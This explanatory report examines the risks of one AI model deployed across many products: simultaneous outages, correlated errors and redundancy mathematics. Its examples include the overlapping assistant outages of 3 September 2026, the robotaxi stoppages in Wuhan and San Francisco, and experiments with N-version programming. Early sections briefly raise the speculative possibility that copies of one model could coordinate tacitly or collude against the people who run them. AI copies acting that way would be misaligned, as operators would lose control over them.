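# One AI system on many platforms: simultaneous failure, coordination between copies and influence at scale

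## What counts as one AI system on many platforms

A few advanced AI models now run inside a very large number of products. The model behind a popular chat app may also answer a bank's customers, write a software firm's code and steer a robot, so a fault in that model can appear in all of these places at once. Researchers in AI safety and AI policy treat this as a risk separate from how often any single product goes wrong. Their worries range from the mundane, such as services stopping at the same moment, to the more speculative, such as many copies of one model working together against the people who run them. How seriously to take these worries depends a good deal on what "one system" means, and people use the phrase in several ways.

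### One model in four places

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that takes in data and predicts, classifies or generates something. Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm feeds the network enormous numbers of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong, so nobody writes the model's behaviour by hand. The trained model is in effect a very large file of numbers, and a company can copy it like any other file.

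Suppose a company trains such a model and it is then used in four places. The company runs its own chat app. A bank pays for access and uses the model on its help desk. A software firm uses it to write and test code, and a warehouse uses it to direct a robot. The robot is the least familiar use, but developers do adapt general models to control machines, and Bengio and colleagues list Google's Gemini Robotics among their examples.

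The company that trains or serves the model is the provider. Each of the four uses is a deployment, with its own instructions and permissions. The bank might instruct the model to discuss fees but never investments, and might let it look up a balance but not move money. The platform is whatever the deployment acts through: the app, the bank's software, the firm's code base, or the robot's wheels and gripper.

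A copy is one running instance of the model. If ten thousand customers are chatting with a bank's AI system at the same time, ten thousand copies are running. They all have the same weights, but each has only one customer's conversation to work from. What one copy reads does not change the others' weights unless the provider later trains the model further.

The coding and warehouse deployments are also agents, which means they take actions over many steps instead of only answering. Developers build an agent by adding software that gives a model tools such as a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. This matters for safety because an agent may delete a file before anyone notices the mistake, whereas a customer can ignore a bad answer.

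You often can't tell from a product's name which model it runs. Bengio and colleagues point out that GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, web access and other parts. The Gemini app also offers more than one model. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that free accounts have had only Google's Flash-Lite model since 9 October 2026, while the stronger Gemini 4 Argon is open only to consumers who pay, so two people who both use Gemini may be using different weights.

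### Four senses of "one system"

In the most obvious sense, deployments are one AI system when they share weights. The bank's help desk and the chat app do, so if training left the model with a wrong rule about some tax allowance, both can make the same error. They won't make it every time, because models can respond differently to identical inputs and the bank's instructions may keep tax from coming up. Shared weights therefore make errors correlated, meaning that they occur in the same cases more often than they would if the systems were independent. Shared weights can also leave every copy open to the same attack.

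Deployments can also share a provider and its infrastructure (data centres, networks and login services), so they can all stop at once. A provider may serve a dozen different models from one building, and a power failure there takes down all twelve. Deployments can share weights without sharing infrastructure, too. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so two hospitals can run the same one on their own machines. They may well misread the same scan, but a server failure at one hospital doesn't affect the other.

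Shared instructions and updates also tie deployments together. A provider can write standing instructions for all its deployments, add a filter, or replace the model with a new version overnight. Bengio and colleagues observe that whoever hosts a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, while the developer of an open-weight model can neither recall it nor guarantee that users will install a correction. But a bad update or an intruder's tampering could spread to every deployment in the same way as a fix.

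Finally, deployments may share a memory or a goal. They might write to a common store of notes, send one another messages, or work on parts of one job. In a system for reviewing research literature, for example, a lead agent might divide the question among subagents. Together they are one system in roughly the way a team is, and they need not have the same weights, since a developer could combine several providers' models. Sharing a memory or a goal lets deployments act together on purpose, but it also lets one agent's error pass into the next agent's work.

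In the example, the four deployments have no such tie. The copy that answers a bank customer receives no information about the robot. Even if the same AI is everywhere, concluding that a single agent is everywhere requires a further argument. Two copies can have the same weights without pursuing a common aim, and showing that they do pursue one would require evidence about their behavior. Copies might conceivably reach matching choices without communicating (tacit coordination), or help one another in ways that their operators forbid (collusion), but neither follows from the weights alone.

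### Three hard cases

Suppose two rival tutoring apps call the same model from the same provider, but have different owners, instructions and pupil records. A parent who pays for both as a safeguard gets very little extra protection, because an outage at the provider stops both apps and a weakness in the model's algebra affects both. If one company rewrites its instructions badly, though, only its own pupils suffer. The apps therefore count as one system when the fault is in the model or its supply, but as two when the fault is in what one company has built on top of the model.

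Two different models trained on much the same data are harder to classify. Their weights differ, and their providers, infrastructure and updates may differ too. They count as two systems in all four senses. Yet Bengio and colleagues report that separately developed models "seem to process information in similar ways" and may therefore share vulnerabilities. This could happen because developers draw on the same public internet, and because some train a "student" model directly on the outputs of another firm's "teacher" model, a method called distillation. Attackers may also be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses that similar closed models share.

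It seems better to describe this case as two systems whose errors may be correlated, and then to measure how strongly. An outage or a botched update at one provider still leaves the other's model running as before. A fifth sense, "same ancestry", would cover the case, but it would also include nearly every large model, since so many learn from the same web pages.

The last case is a hypothetical company's fleet of driverless taxis. Every car runs the same driving program, one control centre serves them all, updates go out overnight, and the cars pool reports of closed roads on a common map. This fleet is one system in all four senses. It is far more unified than the help desk and the warehouse robot, which share little beyond a model and a provider.

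The fleet's driving program is a narrow system, built for a single kind of task. Bengio and colleagues give chess programs and the software that ranks web search results as examples of narrow AI. A general-purpose system can perform many kinds of task, in many sectors. A fault in the driving program could block streets or injure people across a city, but it could not also corrupt a bank's code or misinform a patient. Unity and generality are separate properties, so a system can be highly unified and still narrow, as the taxi fleet is. The border between narrow and general is blurry. Bengio and colleagues count some models that predict the structure of proteins as general-purpose, because biologists can adapt them to a variety of other tasks.

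### Common cause, cascade and coincidence

Several deployments may fail at about the same time for one of three reasons. One fault may have hit them all (a common cause), one failure may have put extra load on the next system or misled it (a cascade), or separate faults may have coincided.

Some arithmetic shows how little coincidence can explain. Suppose each of the four deployments is out of action 1% of the time, about a quarter of an hour a day. If the failures are independent, the chance of finding any two particular deployments down together is the product of their separate chances:

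P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

If the four deployments fail independently, the chance that all four are down at once is one in a hundred million, or about a third of a second a year. If every outage instead comes from the provider's data centre, each deployment is still down 1% of the time. Each customer sees the same reliability, and measuring the products one at a time would not reveal the difference, but all four are now down together for more than three and a half days a year.

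Common causes and cascades often occur together. Bengio and colleagues give the example of New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The storm was a common cause of disruption to airports, roads and railways. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but the delays on the roads and railways cascaded into further flight delays because airline staff couldn't get to work.

In the running example, if the chat app and the help desk both give the same wrong tax rule, the errors have a common cause in the model, and correcting the model should fix both. If the coding agent instead writes a faulty program for looking up balances, the bank installs it, and the help desk then gives customers the wrong figures, the failure is a cascade. Retraining the help-desk copy would not help, because it handled the bad data correctly. The remedy is to test the program before the bank relies on it.

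With these distinctions in place, the kinds of trouble that people tend to run together come to five:

1. Deployments stop together when something they all depend on fails.
2. Deployments err together when they get the same cases wrong while otherwise running normally.
3. A single change or attack reaches every copy when a provider's update, or an intruder's trick, alters what the model does everywhere.
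4. Copies act together when their separate actions add up to a joint course of action, with or without anyone having planned it.
5. One system influences many people when the same model shapes what millions of them read, believe or decide, even if nothing has malfunctioned.

Customers notice an outage within minutes, but when a system gives the same wrong answer in a thousand separate conversations, the mistakes can seem small and unrelated.

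### How many users, how few models

Two assistants now have more than a billion users each. In *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, Schwartz (2026) reported in November that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months, according to an interview with OpenAI's Adam Fry. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced on 28 October that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before. Many people presumably use both, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

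A person can depend on one of these models through an employer or a bank without ever opening a chat app. Other companies send requests to Google's models from their own software, and Rijo puts this traffic at nearly 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute, more than four times the level of a year earlier. In July, Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reported that nearly 90% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, use its Gemini Enterprise product.

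The measurement firm Comscore tracked seven assistants in the United States and found that ChatGPT's share of all prompts fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Their combined share fell only from 87% to 80%, so the market remains nearly as concentrated as it was. Comscore did not disclose its panel sizes or margins of error, but *ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half of the AI Assistant Market* (Pearl, 2026) reports a similar figure from another firm, Sensor Tower, which put ChatGPT at 46.4% of the assistant market on 31 May.

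There are so few suppliers largely because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the important models come from the United States and China. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a small number of models now underpin applications used by billions of people in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, and that this creates single points of failure. A fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. Regulators and developers struggle to keep track of which applications use a given model, and fixing a model after release disrupts the businesses that rely on it.

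This argument rests mainly on how the industry is built. Bengio and colleagues say that evidence from deployed systems is still limited on the narrower question of whether agents fail together because they run on the same model. Market shares don't settle the matter either. A user who moves from ChatGPT to Gemini is no longer affected by OpenAI's outages and updates, but may still run into the same mistakes, depending on how similar the two companies' models have become.

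## Services and machines that stop at the same time

A simultaneous stoppage is a period when two or more services or machines that normally run separately are all down. A common cause, a cascade or a coincidence can produce one, and each tends to leave a different pattern of failures. With a common cause, the failures should start close together, and engineers should be able to name something that all the services depended on. In a cascade, the second service should fail some time after the first, once the first one's users have moved to it. Coincidental failures happen in no particular order.

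In practice the evidence is hard to interpret, because outsiders mostly have only the companies' status pages, which give rough times and often very little about the cause. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) describes a day in June 2024 when ChatGPT, the AI search service Perplexity and Anthropic's assistant Claude were all down. Perplexity was over capacity after a surge in requests, as one would expect if ChatGPT's users had moved there. Claude's website showed a page-rendering error, which fits that explanation less well.

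### What the services share

The most obvious thing two products can share is a model. When Claude and Grok (the assistant made by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) went down on 3 September 2026, the coding agent Cursor went down too, and its makers blamed the other two outages, 9to5Google reported.

AI models usually run on a cloud, which is computing that a company rents from a supplier such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* describes an AWS failure in October 2025. A timing error in an automated system left one of AWS's databases without an internet address in one region. The fault spread to the services that start new virtual machines, balance traffic and check identities. The disruption lasted more than 14 hours and affected ChatGPT, Snapchat and the office messaging service Slack.

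Rival AI companies may also be connected through a data centre. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, SpaceXAI owns the chips in a very large data centre of that name in Memphis, Tennessee, and Anthropic signed an agreement in May 2026 to use all its computing capacity. Anthropic's Claude competes with SpaceXAI's Grok, and a customer comparing the two would have no reason to suspect this connection.

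A network fault can also make healthy computers unreachable. In October 2021 a maintenance command disconnected Meta's internal network. Meta's servers then withdrew the routes that the rest of the internet used to find them, so Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp became unreachable at the same time. Meta's internal tools also failed, which slowed the repair. In November 2025 Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, sent its machines an oversized file that crashed the software handling the traffic. Cloudflare has machines all over the world, but this helped little because they all received the file.

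A mistake at one company can disable another company's login service. In June 2025 a faulty policy update at Google Cloud spread worldwide within seconds and disabled many of Google's services for about three hours. One of Cloudflare's storage products depended on a supplier that failed in the same incident, and its failure disabled Access, the Cloudflare service that checks who may enter a company's internal software. An office that rented its computing from Google and bought its login checks from Cloudflare could lose both because of the same mistake.

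### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, all had problems. The following account is based on the companies' status pages and statements, with times in Pacific time.

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An "infrastructure issue" |
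| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | About 10:05 a.m. | An outage at the Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 a.m. | 9:55 a.m., after a first fix at 8:17 | A routing error |

Accounts differ on when OpenAI's trouble ended. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives 9:15, while Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) gives 9:55. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the routing error at about 8:17 and then recorded a second spell of errors, which probably explains the difference.

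ITPro checked the most obvious possible sources of a fault common to all three services, the big clouds and Cloudflare. It found that AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud had reported no downtime that day, and Cloudflare told the site that its services were running normally. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open the possibility that the three share a dependency that doesn't appear on any public status page.

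A common cause is much more plausible for Claude and Grok alone. Their troubles began about seven minutes apart, Anthropic rents chips from SpaceXAI in Memphis, and SpaceXAI publicly apologised to its "impacted compute partners". But Anthropic has not said whether its infrastructure issue was the Memphis outage, and it also rents computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If Anthropic was using all of Colossus 1, Grok was presumably running on other machines, and a shared fault would have to lie in something that served both sets of machines, such as the power supply. Claude recovered about fifty minutes before Grok, perhaps because Anthropic moved its work to other data centres or because the two faults were separate.

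Anthropic's status page logged trouble seven minutes before SpaceXAI's did, which suggests that Grok's users did not overload Claude, though such a short gap is weak evidence. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's posts, which show that its engineers had identified the cause within fifteen minutes of their first notice. They did not make the cause public.

A cascade is more plausible for ChatGPT, which failed more than an hour after the other two. ITPro noted that some people on X suggested users of Claude and Grok had flocked to it. OpenAI blamed a routing error and did not mention a surge. Both explanations could be true, because extra traffic can expose a routing fault that would otherwise have done no harm, but nobody outside OpenAI has shown that this happened.

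Google's Gemini may or may not belong on the list. Tauschek cites a sharp rise in complaints and failed requests between about 7:45 and 8:15 a.m., but Google never confirmed an incident. That half hour falls almost exactly within the time of OpenAI's routing error. ChatGPT's users may have turned to Gemini and slowed it down, or some of the people complaining may have blamed the wrong product.

As for coincidence, Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the two companies' own figures for the previous 90 days: ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time and Claude's website 99.4%. If the two services fail independently, both should be down together for

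0.0036 × 0.006 × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.19 hours a year

or about eleven minutes. On 3 September the two incidents overlapped for as much as an hour and a half, which is eight years' worth.

This understates the chance of a coincidence. Four big assistants make six pairs, so if all four were about this reliable, outages at two of them would overlap for that long by chance every year or two. Outages are also probably more common during American office hours, when demand is high and engineers are making changes, which makes overlaps more likely even if the companies have nothing in common. The best guess from the public evidence is that Claude and Grok shared a fault in Memphis and that ChatGPT had a separate fault, perhaps under extra load, but when Tauschek reviewed the day, none of the three companies had published a detailed account of what went wrong.

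If the Memphis explanation is right, a firm that kept Grok as a backup for Claude had no working backup that morning. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that businesses can't judge how likely a repeat is when providers leave the cause unclear.

### Are AI outages becoming more common?

*AI risk surface has shifted* (Advanced Television, 2026) describes how the measurement firm Ookla looked for a trend in outages using records from Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. Ookla took 471 days of American data, from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026, with 3.72 million reports about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the cloud platforms AWS and Azure. It counted a disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports.

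The four assistants together had 6 disruption days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of those 51, Gemini 7, Copilot 3 and ChatGPT 2.

The rise is probably real, but the threshold exaggerates the differences between services. Hardly anyone reported problems with Claude in early 2025, so its median for the whole period is low, and a moderately bad day in 2026 could pass ten times that figure. ChatGPT needs far more complaints to reach its own threshold. It accounted for four of the five largest days in the data, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025, but had only two disruption days in the following quarter. Downdetector counts complaints, so its figures also rise with the number of users and can miss failures in automated systems, such as a bank's software.

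Ookla also did not measure how often the assistants failed together, because two services with trouble on the same date add two to its count. Its figures do show how easily overlaps arise by chance. Claude had disruptions on 39 of the 90 days in early 2026. If the other assistants' twelve disruption days had fallen at random, about five of them would have landed on Claude's. The providers' own figures support this. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) notes that Anthropic reported about 99.05% availability for its paid programming interface over the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption, and calls this substandard for business software.

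### The November 2026 outages and the CrowdStrike baseline

The largest recent cluster of stoppages mostly hit ordinary software. *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) lists the failures day by day. On Thursday 12 November, Microsoft's Outlook email failed for users in more than 70 countries. On Friday, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, grounded flights nationwide. By Monday, customers of Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and two other banks were having trouble reaching their accounts, and United Airlines was delaying departures. On Tuesday, Apple's iCloud and App Store faltered, and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down.

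Experts in Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) attributed the outages to companies hurrying to repair security flaws that AI had helped to find, though many people had suspected an attack. Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) reported that some of the repairs broke the systems they were supposed to protect. Stanciuc's *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (2026) found that the banks and the NSA had reportedly reached the same conclusion about their own failures.

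*Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company's AI tools were finding flaws at a "breakneck" speed. He said fear of hackers led Microsoft to release fixes at once, without its usual careful testing. Companies used to install such fixes on a weekend night, when few people would notice a mistake, but now they often install them in the middle of the week.

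This doesn't explain every outage. Investigators traced the FAA's stoppage to a newly installed router at a small radar site in Arkansas, and a week later nobody could say whether it was faulty, sabotaged or badly set up. Nadella described Microsoft's outage as a "perfect storm" involving a bug that had gone unnoticed in its systems. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes the journalist John Herrman, who thought the cluster of outages was probably a "lumpy coincidence".

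Herrman and the experts can both be right, because a shared pressure makes coincidences more common. Suppose twenty large organisations each have a 2% chance of a serious outage in any given week, independently of one another. The chance that five or more have one in the same week is about 1 in 26,000. Now suppose that hurried repairs raise each organisation's chance to 10%. The chance of five or more goes up to about 1 in 23. The outages still have separate faults, and fixing the banks would do nothing for Outlook, but a cluster that nobody would have seen in a lifetime now turns up a couple of times a year. (The percentages are invented for the illustration.)

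So AI's main role in November was to find flaws, and the damage did not require any AI service to stop. Going slower is not an easy remedy, because attackers can exploit the same flaws until they are fixed.

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 shows that many services can stop at once even when no advanced AI is involved. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system. On 19 July it sent its customers a faulty configuration file, which made the software read memory that it shouldn't have and crashed the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, fewer than 1% of all Windows computers. The crashes hit airlines, hospitals and banks, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

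CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Most of the disruption came afterwards, because computers that crashed on starting couldn't download a correction, and technicians often had to go to each machine and delete the file by hand. The AI outages of 3 September were over within four hours because the providers could make repairs in their own data centres, which makes a hosted AI service easier to restore than software on millions of separate computers. This advantage is smaller when the AI directs machines that can get stuck in awkward places.

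### Robotaxis that stop in traffic

On the evening of Tuesday 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), and officials went out with Apollo Go staff to deal with the cars. A traffic officer said at least 100 vehicles had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some had been stuck for nearly two hours.

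The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, so perhaps a tenth of it stopped, or more if the true number was well above the officer's minimum. Police said that nobody was hurt, although one video appeared to show a collision. They suspected a "system failure" but said that they were still investigating. That could mean a fault in the driving program, the control centre or the network link between them, and the lesson for other fleets depends on which it was. For instance, if a safety check in the software made the cars stop when they lost contact with the control centre, each car was doing what its designers intended.

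The cause is clearer in an earlier case in San Francisco. In December 2025 a failure at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of the city and put traffic lights out. Robotaxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. At many of these junctions the cars also sent requests to Waymo's remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff couldn't keep up, and dozens of cars stopped and blocked streets. Waymo suspended the service, and later changed the software so that its cars would cross such junctions more decisively.

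Such a queue builds up quickly. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally get 5. If a power cut raises the number to 40, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes for an answer. The power cut was the common cause, and the overload of the remote staff turned it into a cascade. The driving program had no bug in the usual sense, and the rule about asking for help is sensible for a car that meets one broken light.

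When a single car can't trust its sensors or has lost its connection, stopping is usually the safest thing it can do, as long as other drivers have room to go around it and someone will soon come to move it. Three cars stopped side by side close a three-lane road, and they may block an ambulance or the truck coming to tow them. Staff who can rescue two or three cars in an evening can't rescue a hundred. Engineers won't find these problems if they test the stopping rule on one car at a time.

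Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy at University College London, made a similar point about Wuhan. He told the BBC that driverless cars may well be safer than human drivers on average but can still "go wrong in completely new ways". Human drivers fall ill or make mistakes one at a time.

The Next Web suggests that remote staff can keep passengers in a stopped car from being trapped rather than just inconvenienced, and that Waymo has such staff while Baidu's Wuhan fleet doesn't. The San Francisco case makes that doubtful, because the cars there stopped as a result of waiting for remote staff. Remote staff help in a mass failure only if there are enough of them to handle it, and paying that many people to sit idle the rest of the time is expensive. Pulling over to the kerb would be better than stopping in a lane, but the car would have to drive a little further despite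 the fault.

### Switching provider or working by hand

The standard advice after 3 September was to have a fallback. Dai recommended using more than one model and planning for work to continue without any. Preparation kept Netflix running in February 2017, when an AWS engineer mistyped a command and took down a storage service that much of the web relied on. Engineers had designed Netflix to survive the loss of individual parts.

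A second provider protects only against failures in layers that it doesn't share with the first. A help desk might need a model, a cloud, a data centre, a network and a login service all working at once, each available 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, the help desk is available about 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵) and down for about 44 hours a year. Adding a second, independent model but keeping the other four layers reduces the downtime only to about 35 hours. Tauschek advises tracing everything that each service depends on before counting two model names as separate supplies.

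The backup also has to handle everyone else who switches to it. ChatGPT took half of the prompts in Comscore's June count. If it stopped and all its users moved, the other six assistants would together face double their usual demand. A provider that can handle 30% more than its usual demand would then have to turn away about 35% of requests. Automatic retries make this worse, because a program that retries a failed request three times sends four requests instead of one. Engineers can limit the damage with a "circuit breaker", code that stops sending requests for a while after repeated failures.

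Even when the second provider has spare capacity, its model may not follow the bank's instructions in the same way or work with the same tools. Tauschek recommends testing the model in advance on real requests, and keeping the account and contract active so that the switch takes minutes. It also helps to keep the emergency instructions somewhere that will stay available during the outage. In the 2017 outage, AWS had trouble updating its status page because the page's control panel used the storage service that had failed.

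Agents need extra care because an outage can interrupt them mid-job. A chat user who loses an answer can ask again, but a coding agent may have changed only half the files it was supposed to, and a payments agent may have sent money without recording it. Developers can regularly save the agent's progress outside the provider's systems and give the agent actions that are safe to repeat, such as setting a limit to £500. Repeating a £500 payment would send the money twice.

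Working by hand avoids the shared layers almost entirely, provided that staff can still reach the records they need, but it can't handle the same volume. A bank whose AI system is talking to ten thousand customers can't call up ten thousand clerks. It can send customers with stolen cards to the clerks it has and ask everyone else to wait, which works for three hours but probably not for three days. The bank also has to keep employing people who know the job, and it may have bought the AI system partly to employ fewer of them. A passenger stuck on a ring road in Wuhan couldn't take over from the software at all and had to wait for someone to reach the car.

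A fallback also needs a trigger. Tauschek suggests that firms test their providers continually and set alarms for slow, failed or garbled responses. These alarms would have gone off on 3 September, but they would not detect a model that kept responding promptly with wrong answers.

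## The same mistake made in many places

If a bank's help desk and a tutoring app use the same model, and it has learned a wrong tax rule, each company sees a few errors, about as many as it expected, and neither can tell that the other is getting the same ones.

Such errors are correlated, meaning they coincide more often than they would if the systems failed independently. Two systems fail independently if learning that one has failed on a case doesn't change how likely the other is to fail on it. Testing this requires running both systems on the same cases, because their separate error rates don't show how often they fail together.

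### Five systems with one shared fault

Suppose a bank uses AI to screen payments for fraud and buys five systems, so that a fraudulent payment gets through only if all five miss it. If each system misses a share p of frauds, and the n systems are independent, then

P(all n fail) = pⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 5 this is 10⁻¹⁰, or one fraud in ten billion.

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants don't rely on this formula alone, because pumps and generators can fail for a shared reason. A handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes a simple alternative, the beta factor model. It splits each component's chance of failure into two parts. A share β comes from common causes that knock out every component at once, and the rest comes from causes peculiar to each one. So

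P(all n fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If β is 0.1, the first term is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and the second is 0.009⁵, which is negligible. About one fraud in a thousand therefore gets past all five systems, ten million times the rate the first formula gives.

Nearly all the benefit of adding systems comes from the second one. One system misses 1 fraud in 100, two together miss about 1 in 925, and five together miss about 1 in 1,000. Adding more systems cannot bring the rate below βp, but halving β would halve that minimum.

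The model is crude, since a common cause might affect only three of the five systems. The NRC uses a more detailed method that allows for partial failures, but its handbook says the beta factor can be useful where data on shared failures are scarce, as they are for AI. The value of 0.1 here is only for illustration. The handbook also warns that a different manufacturer doesn't necessarily mean a different design. The NRC's analysts usually treat a plant's emergency diesel generators as vulnerable to the same common causes even when different companies made them, because the generators probably share an environment and maintenance practices. A bank that buys models from two companies has similar reasons not to assume that they will fail independently.

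### The average and the spread

Correlation has a different effect when the systems serve separate customers instead of backing one another up. Suppose a thousand businesses each run a deployment that has a 1% chance of making a serious error on any given day. On average ten of them fail each day. How far the number strays from ten depends on its variance:

Variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two deployments. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The part outside the square brackets is the variance for independent deployments. The part inside grows with n because each deployment can fail alongside n − 1 others, so even a small ρ can make the variance much larger when n is large.

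With n = 1,000, p = 0.01 and ρ = 0, the variance is 9.9. The standard deviation (its square root) is about 3, so most days have between 4 and 16 failures. With ρ = 0.3, the average is still 10, but the variance is about 2,977 and the standard deviation about 55.

A standard deviation of 55 around an average of 10 could come from about seven unrelated failures on an ordinary day and, roughly once a year, a day when all thousand deployments fail. (In the beta factor model, ρ is almost equal to β when failures are rare.) A more graded kind of correlation could give the same average and the same ρ with no failures on about 86% of days and more than a hundred on about 3%. So ρ measures the spread but doesn't determine how bad the worst day will be.

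Correlation changes the spread of harm but not its average if each failure does the same amount of damage, but the damage often depends on how many failures happen at once. A support team that can fix ten bad decisions a day may be overwhelmed by a thousand, much as Waymo's remote staff were when the traffic lights went out in San Francisco. The average harm then rises even though the average number of failures hasn't changed. On the other hand, people are more likely to notice a thousand failures in one day than ten a day for a hundred days, and one correction may fix them all.

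The right value of ρ for real deployments is unknown, and it must vary widely. Two banks that use the same model to answer the same tax question could have highly correlated errors. The warehouse robot has the same weights but is not used for tax questions, so it would not make those errors.

### Programs written independently

Long before AI systems wrote software, engineers hoped that programs built separately would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams independently write the same program, and the computer runs every version and uses the majority output. Airbus used a related scheme with two programs in the slat and flap controls of its A310 aircraft, and the system disconnected if the programs disagreed.

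*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, put each program through 200 acceptance tests, and then ran all the programs on the same million random cases. Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases.

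Two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two cases, eight of the programs failed together. Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. For instance, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, which will be either 0 or 180 degrees if they do, and more than one student forgot about 180. The shared faults turned up at both universities, so the students had not simply picked up the same habits from the same teachers.

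Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others for everyone. When they asked the students which parts had given them most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the mathematics of this idea, which goes back to work by Eckhardt and Lee in 1985. For two systems A and B,

P(both fail) = (A's average failure rate) × (B's average failure rate) + covariance

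The covariance is positive if the cases on which A is likely to fail are also the ones on which B is likely to fail. This can happen without either system copying the other, if the same cases are harder than the rest for both.

Extra versions still make software more reliable. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004, or about 1 case in 25,000, for three programs that vote. Voting therefore made the software about 17 times more reliable. People who expected far more had wrongly assumed that the programs would fail independently, which would have given a failure rate of roughly one in a million.

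Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They gave the original specification to five agent tools running 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini that their makers have since replaced, and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with an expected 115.

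One geometry mistake caused much of this. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points are nearly in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that would contain them. Programs written by different companies' agent tools made this mistake. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same cases.

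Ron and colleagues also found that voting helps. A single program failed on 387 cases on average, and a group of three failed on 131. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and voting easily removes the failures of one outlier. Voting helped much less with the circle. In each of the three languages, there were 419 cases on which at least two programs failed together, and the worst groups of three also failed on 419. Not every model made this mistake, since 27 of the 48 programs never failed, including every accepted program from OpenAI's Codex.

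### Models that choose the same wrong answer

A program either passes a test or fails it, but language models can be wrong in many ways, so it helps to check whether they choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this for more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

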